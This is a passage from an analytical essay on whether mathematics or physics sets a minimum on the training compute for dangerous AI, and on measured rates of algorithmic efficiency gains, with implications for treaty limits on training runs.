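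Legg's theorem sets no limit on the predictor's running time, so it bounds only its size. Another of his results, a second predictor, illustrates how far a program can trade size for running time. After reading n bits, this predictor runs every program up to n bits long for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It then picks the first program whose output matches all the bits so far and uses it to guess the next one.

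The whole procedure might fit on a page of code. It eventually learns any sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, which covers practically anything a real computer could produce. The sequences that force a predictor to be large take even longer than that. But since there are about 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs to try, a single guess takes up to

2ⁿ⁺¹ × 2ⁿ⁺¹ = 4ⁿ⁺¹ steps

This reaches about 5 × 10²⁴ steps by the 40th bit, more than Carlsmith's central figure implies for a human lifetime. By the 100th bit it reaches 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps, which would take an H100 about 10³⁸ years at 10¹⁵ steps a second.

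Legg adds that the theorem has a counterpart for running time. Suppose a predictor could learn every sequence that takes a certain time per bit to compute, while using much less time itself. Someone could then run the predictor within that time and output the opposite of each guess, producing a sequence it should be able to learn but always gets wrong. So no AI can predict every opponent that has more computing power than it does. This limit does not set a minimum amount of compute for designing a virus or breaking into a network.

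A useful bound would state the least running time of, say, a one-gigabyte program that can do an expert's job, but nobody has proved one. Legg proved that any given formal system of mathematics has a level of complexity beyond which it cannot be used to prove that a predictor can handle sequences that complex. He puts that level at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system. Very general predictors would then have to demonstrate their power mostly through experiments.

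### Getting the bits into the model

A more down-to-earth argument also appeals to information. An expert AI has to know a great deal, so a certain number of bits must enter the model, and training compute therefore can't shrink forever. The reasoning is sound, but the limit it sets is tiny. Take Byrnes's higher estimate of what a brain remembers, 100 gigabytes, or 8 × 10¹¹ bits. If the computer has to do at least one operation for each bit it takes in, then

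training compute ≥ 8 × 10¹¹ operations

An H100 at top speed could do that in under a millisecond. A human lifetime of learning takes about a trillion times as much compute. Storing every connection in the brain, which Cannell puts at 60 terabytes, would raise the minimum to only half a second of H100 time. These amounts of memory are estimates, and a system that can look things up may need to store much less.

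The argument seems stronger than this because current training methods use far more compute per bit. A token from a vocabulary of 65,000 can carry at most 16 bits on average, so 8 × 10¹¹ bits would take at least 5 × 10¹⁰ tokens. At 16 bits per parameter, the model also needs 5 × 10¹⁰ parameters to store them. If each token passes through all the parameters, the usual formula gives

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹⁰) = 1.5 × 10²² FLOP

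A regulator could use that number, but nearly all of it comes from the assumption that every token must pass through every parameter, which developers have already dropped. If each token used only 3% of the parameters, as in V4-Pro, the total would fall to about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Copying a finished model puts all the right bits into a computer with almost no arithmetic. Training takes a lot of compute because the developer doesn't know in advance which bits are right. The number of bits doesn't set a minimum on the compute needed to find them.

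### Why complexity theory does not help

Computational complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The field has few strong lower bounds, so it is little help in proving that intelligence requires a lot of compute. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow acknowledged that the field had no tools for proving such bounds. Researchers relied instead on unproved assumptions that certain problems are hard, which Fortnow thought they were unlikely to disprove "in the near future".

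Several of the assumptions were disproved in October 2026, including the exponential-time hypothesis. This hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that any method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows slightly more slowly than n. The algorithm also disproved a stronger version of the hypothesis, which Fortnow had listed in 2016.

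The same month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) disproved two more. One held that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes essentially n² steps. Williams's method takes about n^1.9992. For a million numbers the saving is about 1%, if one ignores constant factors, so software won't run noticeably faster. But many experts had believed the assumption. Two years earlier, Bill Gasarch, the blog's other author, had drafted a list of reasons for believing it, which he published in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The first reason was that many people had tried to find a faster method and failed. People who infer a minimum amount of compute for AI from the failure to find more efficient methods are relying on the same kind of evidence, after a much shorter search.

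#### What has been proved

Mathematicians now have a strong lower bound for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), the operation on which AI models spend most of their compute. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) traces how researchers lowered the exponent to 2.81 in 1969 and to 2.371 by August 2026. In October OpenAI reached 2.25. A month later, according to Gasarch's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), OpenAI proved that the exponent can go no lower for circuits built from the four arithmetic operations, because any such circuit needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions.

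For n = 10,000, the schoolbook method takes 10¹² multiplications, 2,000 times the lower bound of 5 × 10⁸. Even this bound leaves room for much faster methods, though the fastest known ones would probably be faster in practice only for matrices far larger than any in use. The bound also doesn't cover circuits that work on individual bits. More importantly, it applies to multiplying arbitrary matrices exactly, which an AI may not need to do. A designer can use smaller matrices, skip most of the entries or accept approximate answers.

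Another result from November 2026 shows how far the field still is from a bound on computation in general. Anthropic and then OpenAI proved the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, which implies that the permanent, a certain sum over the entries of a matrix, has no efficient formula built from additions and multiplications. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow calls it the most important complexity result of the year so far, but says that it provides no technique for handling the full power of computation. The best-known question about computation in general, P versus NP, is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, and it remains open. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson gives 96% odds that the answer is no.

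A proof that P ≠ NP would place few limits on AI. It would mean that no efficient method solves every case, however large, of certain problems. But people don't solve every case either, and an AI only has to handle the cases that come up. Such theorems also usually describe how the number of steps grows as problems get larger, with unspecified constants, so they often don't give a number for any particular size.

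#### An attempted proof that human-like AI is intractable

Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed in 2024 to have proved that no feasible method could create human-like AI by learning from data. Their "Ingenia theorem" concerns a learner that sees examples of situations and the human behaviour that followed. The learner must find a program that predicts the behaviour at least slightly better than chance. They argued that an efficient way to do this would also solve a problem known to be intractable.

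Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in the proof, which requires a learner that succeeds on any data an efficient process could generate, including data scrambled by a cipher. Human behaviour is much more orderly than that. With "human behaviour" replaced by "labels for photographs", the same proof implies that no computer can learn to recognise the images in ImageNet, a standard collection, though neural networks have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell light pictures from dark ones.

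Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is feasible. A repaired proof that it is infeasible would need to define human-like behaviour mathematically and exactly, and to account for learners whose design happens to suit that behaviour. It would also need to be consistent with the upper bound from human childhood, if a computer can learn as efficiently as a child does.

Predictions about particular skills also confuse the difficulty of all cases with the difficulty of the ones that matter. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) argues that complexity theory accurately measures how hard it is to discover proofs, and that by this measure discovering them is extremely hard. That is true for a machine that must settle every statement it receives, but a machine can prove important theorems without being able to do that. In 2026, AI systems proved VP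 ≠ VNP, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since the late 1970s.

### Watts per intelligence

One recent framework tries to join physics and intelligence in a single bound. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, scores a system's intelligence I as a weighted sum of its performance on a list of tasks, and divides its power use by that score. To get a lower bound on this ratio, Perrier assumes that

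I ≤ αN

where N is the number of irreversible bit operations the system performs and α is a constant, the most intelligence that each one can yield. Landauer's principle sets the energy for N operations, so over a period τ,

watts per unit of intelligence ≥ F × kT ln 2 ÷ (ατ)

where F is a factor for the hardware's waste.

The algebra is simple and correct, but the bound depends on α, and Perrier gives no value for it. Suppose a system with human-level ability does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and erases 10 bits per FLOP. With F set to 1, the formula gives the same 30 microwatts as before. If someone finds an algorithm that does the same work with a thousandth of the erasures, α rises a thousandfold and the bound falls to 0.03 microwatts. To fix α permanently, one would have to know the most efficient algorithm possible, which the bound was supposed to help determine.

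The assumption is also open to doubt. Perrier justifies it by arguing that planning means imagining several futures and then merging or discarding them, which loses information. But a reversible computer could keep a record of the discarded futures and later undo the work, so it is unclear why good planning should require many erasures. Perrier acknowledges that the framework assumes a link between intelligence and irreversible computation, and that it is unclear how far this link holds. A second theorem in the paper, which bounds intelligence per watt, is no more usable because, as written, it adds a quantity measured per second to a number without units.

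### How little the proven limits exclude

No theorem establishes that a dangerous model needs more than 10²⁰ FLOP of training compute, or rules out the 10¹⁷ FLOP that follows from taking Forethought's twelve orders of magnitude literally. One H100 can do about 10²⁰ FLOP in a day at top speed. A treaty that banned every larger training run would set its limit a hundred thousand times below V4-Pro's training compute, but still about a hundred million times above the compute needed to read in 100 gigabytes.

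Mathematics rules out machines too small to store the information a dangerous AI needs. That probably excludes a pocket calculator, but nobody has proved how much information is needed. The case against machines that small rests on what brains and existing models need, which is evidence only about those particular designs.

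## How fast the compute for a fixed capability has fallen

Physics and mathematics allow the compute needed to fall by many more orders of magnitude, so the main evidence on how fast it falls is what developers have achieved. Researchers measure this by choosing a fixed capability, such as a score on a set of tests, and finding the least training compute anyone had used to reach it by each date. If the record was 10²⁴ FLOP at the start of a year and 10²³ at the end, the compute needed fell tenfold that year. Each new record lowers the best known upper bound on the minimum compute.

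This is catch-up progress, in which one developer reaches a capability first and others then reach it with less compute. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the strongest models. It is harder to measure because it requires estimating how much compute an old method would have needed to match a new model, and usually nobody has run the old method at that size. Researchers instead train small models with the old method and extrapolate. Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier, since followers know the capability is reachable, often know roughly how to reach it, and can train on the first model's outputs. Catch-up progress is the main problem for a limit on training compute, because a group working below the limit would usually be seeking a capability that some larger developer already has.

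Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the treaty proposal against superintelligence, gives a simple example with two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and learned from 18 trillion tokens, which comes to about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with a tenth added for later training. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later. It uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train and outperforms the older model. An elevenfold reduction in that time corresponds to

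11^(12/7.5) ≈ 46

or 46-fold a year.

Comparing two models can also give a badly wrong rate of improvement. In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that carelessly extrapolating from this gap would imply a 5¹²-fold improvement a year, or about 240 million-fold. The gap arose because the two companies were already using different methods, not because anyone's methods improved fivefold in that month.

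### Lines through record-setting models

The more direct of the two main methods repeats such comparisons over many models. In December 2025, Scher applied it to models released since 2023, using Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each score (5, 10, 15 and so on), he picked the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. A straight line fitted to these models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the annual rate at which the compute needed for that score fell.

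The compute needed fell about 9-fold a year at a score of 20, about 16-fold at 40 and about 30,000-fold at 45. No trend line had more than eight models on it, and some had only two. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and an average that Scher weighted by judgment was 57-fold. After considering other research, he settled on about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Epoch AI lists this estimate among its sources.

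DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher predicted that within a year someone would reach a score of 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper who had criticised Scher's method, predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a thirteenfold reduction, with an interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. They disagreed far more about the method than about this result, though Shah added that the target would probably overstate true catch-up progress. The forecast period has now ended. Scoring the forecasts requires a compute estimate for the most efficient small models of 2026 and an index with the same tests, but Scher expected the tests to change.

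The measured rate of decline can depend more on the chosen score than on anything else. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, studied programs that classify photographs. The compute needed to label 60% of the pictures correctly halved every 7.7 months, or fell about threefold a year. For 88%, roughly the best anyone had achieved, it halved every 0.67 months, or fell about 250,000-fold a year. Few models reach high scores, and those that do have done so only recently. The first has often used much more compute than it needed, so the next few models may reduce the requirement sharply within months.

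Gaps and errors in the data also tend to make the lines too steep. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, was the first model in Scher's data to score above each of 5, 10, 15 and 20. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already scored 8.3, but it doesn't count because it has no compute estimate. The method uses the lowest compute at each score, so a figure that is too low becomes a record, while one that is too high usually makes no difference. An early version of Scher's analysis found that compute fell about 200-fold a year because the database had wrong figures for a couple of models.

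### Fitted statistical models

The other method assumes a formula that relates capability, compute and time, and fits it to all the models at once. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of this kind. It used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predicted two standard collections of text. It estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is 2.8-fold a year, usually rounded to three, which matches the 200% annual gain that Alexander used to correct Cotra's forecast. A recalculation with updated data widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold. The estimate is now best treated as historical, because it covers only pretraining and its data end before the first reasoning models, which write out long working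 before they answer.

The Rosetta Stone paper covers newer models. It combines 1,324 results, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single capability score for each model. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The paper then assumes that

S = k × ln F + b

where S is the capability score, F is the training compute, k is how much a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its methods and data.

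To find k, the researchers used models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. Within such a family b stays the same, so any difference in score should come from compute. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points. Once k is known, b for any other model is S − k × ln F. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. If S is to stay the same while b rises by that much, k × ln F must fall by the same amount, so the compute needed falls each year by a factor of

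e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Small changes in k have a large effect on the estimate because k is in the exponent. With the Llama 2 family's k of 0.20, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about fourfold a year. With Llama 3.1's k of 0.12, it falls about twentyfold a year, and the researchers don't know why that family is so different. Estimating k from all models together gives only about threefold. That figure is biased downwards because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so some of the effect of better methods is counted as an effect of compute. A regression that estimates the effects of compute and time together gives twentyfold.

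The formula also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale, but Gundlach and colleagues found much larger gains in larger training runs (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025).

Anson Ho, the lead author of both the 2024 study and the Rosetta Stone paper, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. The review adds a fitted estimate by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker to those above:

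| Estimate | Method | Annual fall in training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Fitted formula | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Fitted formula | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Rosetta Stone, main estimate | Fitted formula | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Rosetta Stone, regression | Fitted formula | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Rosetta Stone, direct comparison | Lines | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
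| Scher, own overall guess | Lines and other evidence | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

The ranges differ in kind. Scher's is an 80% interval around a personal judgment, while the range for direct comparison is just the spread across ten levels of capability. In the review's chart, the error bars run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

Ho concedes that the evidence "looks pretty shoddy" but doubts that so many approaches would all give several-fold gains a year by coincidence. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That one comparison implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. Ho also tries to include the later stages of training, and his best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, since most of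 them use the same few compute figures and some of the same tests. The choice of rate soon matters, because after six years a rate of tenfold a year has cut the compute needed over 1,000 times further than a rate of threefold.

### What could make the figures wrong

The 2024 formula treats all developers in a given year as equally good. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how much this could distort the result. Consider a simplified version that looks only at the amount of training data, D, and ignores the part of the loss that nothing can remove:

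L = B × D^(−β) × e^(−γt)

Here t is time in years, β is how much extra data helps, γ is how much the loss improves each year at a fixed amount of data, and B is a constant. The rate of progress is γ/β, the amount by which ln D can shrink each year while the loss stays the same.

The estimate is biased if the quality of companies' methods is correlated with how much data they use. For example, a company with excellent methods might beat its rivals with a modest amount of data, while a weaker rival uses a huge amount to try to make up the difference. The formula has no term for the quality of a company's methods, so the fit makes extra data look nearly useless, and β comes out too low and γ/β too high. If the companies with the best methods also have the most data, the error goes the other way. In Whitfill's simulations, with a true rate of 45% a year, a moderate correlation in one direction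 produced an estimate of 16.5%, and an equally strong one in the other direction produced 93%.

Experiments that keep the methods fixed put β at around 0.37. The 2024 fit put it at around 0.04, which suggests that the estimated growth rate may be about nine times too high. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, efficiency would grow by about 13% a year instead of 200%. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two kinds of study differ in many other ways. The original paper attributes the gap to the size of the models in its data.

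Whitfill extends the warning to nearly every estimate based on existing models. The warning applies less to catch-up progress than to the 2024 formula, because drawing a line through record-setting models doesn't require estimating β. Alibaba also matched an older model with an eleventh of the compute in under eight months, which would be very hard to explain if methods improved by 13% a year.

The lines have a related weakness at their starting points. Shah argued that Scher's result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods by using a lot of compute. If so, some of the apparent progress after them would be other companies doing what they could already have done. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, came out about a week after Grok 3 and scored in the same band, with much less compute by Epoch AI's estimate.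 When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average dropped from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah accepted that the two models were not the main cause of the result, and prefers the median because it is less sensitive to outliers.

#### Tests that leak

The newer estimates rely on test scores, which can be inflated. Test questions end up in training data over time, and developers train for the tests that the public uses to judge them. A small new model may therefore match an older one's score without being as useful. Scher agreed with Shah that this is an important limitation.

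The Rosetta Stone paper looked for the effect by rating models separately on tests whose results leading companies publish and on tests whose results they don't. Ratings were 0.12 points higher on the first kind, a gap that chance could easily explain. If the gap were real, it would be equivalent to doubling compute, given k of 0.168. That would make a threefold gain look sixfold if the whole gap opened up within a single year, but would inflate each year's gain much less if it built up over several years.

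Scher's index also makes older models look worse than they were at what people wanted from them at the time. It gives a lot of weight to tasks in which a model uses software tools, and almost nobody trained models for that in 2023. Scher accepts this distortion because he wants to know how little compute could soon be enough to match today's models at today's tasks.

#### Costs that move from training to running

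Reasoning models score better by generating more text for each question, so some of the compute they need moves from training to running the model. Qwen3-30B-A3B generated about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, seven times as many as Qwen2.5-72B. Shah complained that training compute used to be a good proxy for how much compute an ability needs, but no longer is with reasoning models.

In December 2025, Scher replied that running costs are too small to stop anyone bent on harm, citing a study in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah agreed that the cost wouldn't matter for a catastrophically dangerous model, but thought existing models were far from that point and that costs do matter for ordinary useful work. A year later, GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed $168 to break into AISI's hardest test network, which supports Scher's view.

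Scher's way of counting is the right one for a limit on training runs, because a run below the limit is allowed no matter how much text the model later generates. The extra text does affect how many chips someone needs to use the model at a given speed.

#### Missing data on post-training

Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Scher assumed that it was less than 10% of pretraining compute for most of the models in his data, and named Grok 4 as an exception. Leaving out post-training can bias the estimated rate of decline in either direction. If newer models use more post-training compute, ignoring it understates their total compute and makes the decline look too fast. But an estimate based on pretraining loss also misses the abilities that post-training adds, which can make the decline look too slow.

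Post-training may add large gains. Epoch AI lists rough estimates of 5- to 30-fold for individual techniques, and about tenfold for the first reasoning models on science and mathematics tests. Each is a one-time gain, so these estimates don't show how much post-training improves each year. Anthropic has put that improvement at threefold a year, but calls the figure informal and gives no reasoning for it.

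On balance, the objections are a stronger reason to distrust any precise number than to return to the threefold estimate, which even Shah considers too low for catch-up progress. Ho's tenfold is a sensible central estimate for recent years if one takes the range around it equally seriously.

### The price of running a model

Many of the figures quoted for AI getting cheaper measure the price of using a model, not the compute needed to train one. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that price has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or about thirteenfold a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08).

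*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes that research and compares two models on a test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, scoring 75% with a version of OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. The price fell about eightyfold a year, far faster than average, because the level of performance was new. Prices fall about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

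Other measurements are lower. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimate that the price of a fixed capability fell five- to tenfold a year for leading models. To isolate the effect of better methods, they looked only at open models, which reduces the effect of changing profit margins, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about threefold a year.

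*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) holds capability, speed and several other features fixed and finds that prices fall 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold. The price of any one version hardly falls, so buyers save money mainly by switching to newer models. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that quality-adjusted prices per token fell no more than about twofold a year. Zhu found no fall in the price per completed task, because reasoning models generate so many more tokens. Leaving out tests with suspected leaks considerably changed the measured rate of decline but barely changed Zhu's ranking of the models. The estimates differ partly because Roodman follows the cheapest way to reach a score, while the two price indexes cover the whole market, including many models that are not bargains.

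None of these rates is a rate for training compute. What a user pays for an answer is roughly

price = tokens × FLOP per token × cost of one FLOP × markup

The price can fall because chips get cheaper or because a company accepts a smaller profit. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that investors are covering large losses at AI companies, so subsidies may explain some of the fall. Of these causes, only cheaper chips make a compute limit easier to evade, because they make it easier to buy more chips.

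Price is an unreliable guide even to running compute. Scher estimates that running the index's tests costs about $38 with Qwen3-30B-A3B, eleven times the $3.40 it costs with the older Qwen2.5-72B. Yet the newer model uses about a third as much compute to write its answers, roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP compared with 1.2 × 10¹⁸, assuming two FLOP per active parameter per token.

Training compute for a given capability can rise while the price of using it falls. A developer who expects many users may train a smaller model on much more text. A model with half the parameters, trained on four times as many tokens, takes twice as much compute to train but half as much to run per token.

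## What the efficiency gains have come from

The compute needed for a fixed capability will keep falling only if the causes of the fall persist. In the review for Epoch AI, Ho finds the speed of the fall suspicious. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, methods should have become about a million times as efficient between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. Yet the two models have broadly similar designs. Ho thinks efficiency rose so fast partly because a few improvements became more valuable as training runs grew, and partly because developers got much better training data. Better data can also help someone confined to small runs, but improvements that need large runs are of little use to them.

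### Improvements that grow with the size of the run

The simplest kind of improvement cuts the compute needed by the same factor in every run. A scale-dependent improvement is a better method whose efficiency gain grows with the size of the training run. Suppose an old and a new method leave the following amounts of removable loss after C FLOP of training:

old: A₁ × C^(−α₁)

new: A₂ × C^(−α₂)

To match a run of C FLOP with the new method, the old method needs G times as much compute. Setting the two losses equal gives

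G = (A₁/A₂)^(1/α₁) × C^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

If α is the same for both methods, C cancels out and the gain is constant. The two scaling curves are parallel lines on a graph with logarithmic scales. If the new method has the larger α, its line is steeper and the gain grows with every increase in compute.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested whether this happened when the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced the older LSTM from 2017 onwards. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs on the same web text at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3 × 10¹⁶. (A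 revised version of the paper raises the first figure to 7.9.)

The fitted values of α are 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the gain grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. If that continued up to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the gain would be about 10,000-fold. The paper doubles this to account for mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token, bringing the total to 21,400-fold. It treats 2 × 10²³ FLOP as the frontier for 2025, based on a trend across many notable models, though the largest runs that year were far bigger.

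Two changes account for 91% of this total, measured on a logarithmic scale. Moving from the LSTM to an early Transformer improved efficiency 846-fold. The Chinchilla scaling law of 2022 added a further factor of nearly ten by correcting how developers divided compute between model size and data. Under rules published in 2020, most of any extra compute went into larger models, but the amount of data should have grown about as fast as model size. This mistake made almost no difference at 10²⁰ FLOP, but it wasted about nine-tenths of the compute at 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

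Other refinements to the Transformer contributed little. Gundlach and colleagues undid several of them one at a time in a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Multiplying the separate effects of four changes would give a gain of about 3.4-fold. Undoing all four at once increased the compute needed only 1.3-fold, perhaps because the parts of each design work best together, so replacing a single part does extra harm.

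If this account is right, measured efficiency can rise for years without any new inventions. A modern Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year simply because developers keep training larger Transformers. The same models' advantage over a plain Transformer comes from mixture-of-experts and stays constant at a factor of two.

### Five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments

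The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP for Transformers and less than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs. The figure of over 20,000-fold therefore depends on extending the curves by at least five orders of magnitude, and small errors in the slopes can change it greatly. The revised paper estimates a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023. If the difference between the two values of α were 25% smaller or larger, that total could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed.

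LSTMs might also scale better than these experiments suggest, because researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers well and nobody has put comparable work into large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap. Earlier research is mixed. One study of speech models found a steeper curve for Transformers, while another found little difference between Transformers and a partly LSTM design.

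Such extrapolations can be wrong. The 2020 rules that Chinchilla corrected were wrong partly because they were fitted to small models. But the Transformer's advantage grew from about sixfold to 26-fold within the range of the experiments, so the evidence that the gain grows with scale is much stronger than the evidence for its size at 10²³ FLOP.

### What this means for small runs

Suppose a treaty allows training runs of up to 10²² FLOP, and a dangerous model takes 10²⁴ FLOP with present methods. A new method 100 times as efficient at every scale would bring that model within the limit. But suppose the method is 100 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and only three times as efficient in a run of 10²². The largest permitted run would then do what 3 × 10²² FLOP does now, still far short of a dangerous model. If the gain changed smoothly between those two points, the dangerous model would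 take about 7 × 10²² FLOP, a 14-fold reduction rather than a 100-fold one.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calculates that if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP from 2017 to 2025, the methods studied by Gundlach and colleagues would have improved efficiency only 155-fold, instead of 21,400-fold. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven, and almost all of the gain would have come from the one-time switch to the Transformer. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the Gundlach paper, concludes that small models have gained several orders of magnitude less from better methods than people had thought. Forethought infers that a hard limit on the size of training runs would last longer than the usual estimate of threefold annual improvement suggests.

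Mixture-of-experts may strengthen this argument. Forethought cites two studies in which its advantage over a plain Transformer also grows with scale. The estimated advantage is 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. These estimates differ widely, but both exceed the twofold gain that Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

Forethought also gives a reason not to extrapolate from past gains. If different improvements become useful at different scales, researchers have only explored those that mattered at the scales they could reach, and later ones may be quite different. Forethought mainly has in mind runs much larger than today's, but a similar argument can be made about small runs. Leading companies want methods that work in their largest models, and have little use for ones that help only small models. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described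 many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Forethought mentions research suggesting that filtering the training data is one of them, because it helps when compute is low and hurts when compute is high. A group limited to small runs could use the methods that leading companies discard, and might find more by looking for them.

A further reply, from Davidson (2026) in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, is that companies probably measure progress by comparing each model with the one before it, not with an LSTM, so growing training runs inflate the measured gains only a little. (A software intelligence explosion is rapid progress in which AI systems keep improving AI software on a roughly fixed stock of chips.) In one of Davidson's examples, with invented numbers, a company trains a model on 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and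 another on 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the newer model with the old methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the measured gain is about 3.3-fold. At the 2025 scale, the gain from the new methods would have been 2.5-fold.

The correction is small because Davidson holds compute constant. A treaty would push some developers to much smaller runs, where the correction is larger. If the gain in Davidson's example kept shrinking at the same rate, the new methods would have no advantage at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an improvement that helps a leading company can be useless to a group with a thirtieth of its compute.

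However, scale dependence does not easily explain the recent progress in catching up. Both Alibaba models that Scher compared are Transformers, yet the newer one needed only an eleventh of the compute. Mixture-of-experts could explain part of that gain, because only the newer model uses it. Ho adds that models improved over the year before the review without much growth in training compute, which points to better data.

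### Better data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that people credit new algorithms for gains that came mostly from data. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have nearly the same architecture and training method as Meta's Llama 2 but perform much better. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, aimed at the abilities that people test. Companies also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write problems and worked answers. Millidge put the annual revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two firms that supply such data, at around $1 billion each.

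A gain of this kind applies only to the skills the data covers. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 still knows more than Qwen3 about obscure internet forums from 2008, but hardly anybody tests for that. Comparing the two models on the usual tests is like comparing a student who has spent years preparing for an exam with an equally bright one who has never seen the syllabus. Millidge bases this account on experience, without detailed measurements, and proposed testing it directly by training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change helps more.

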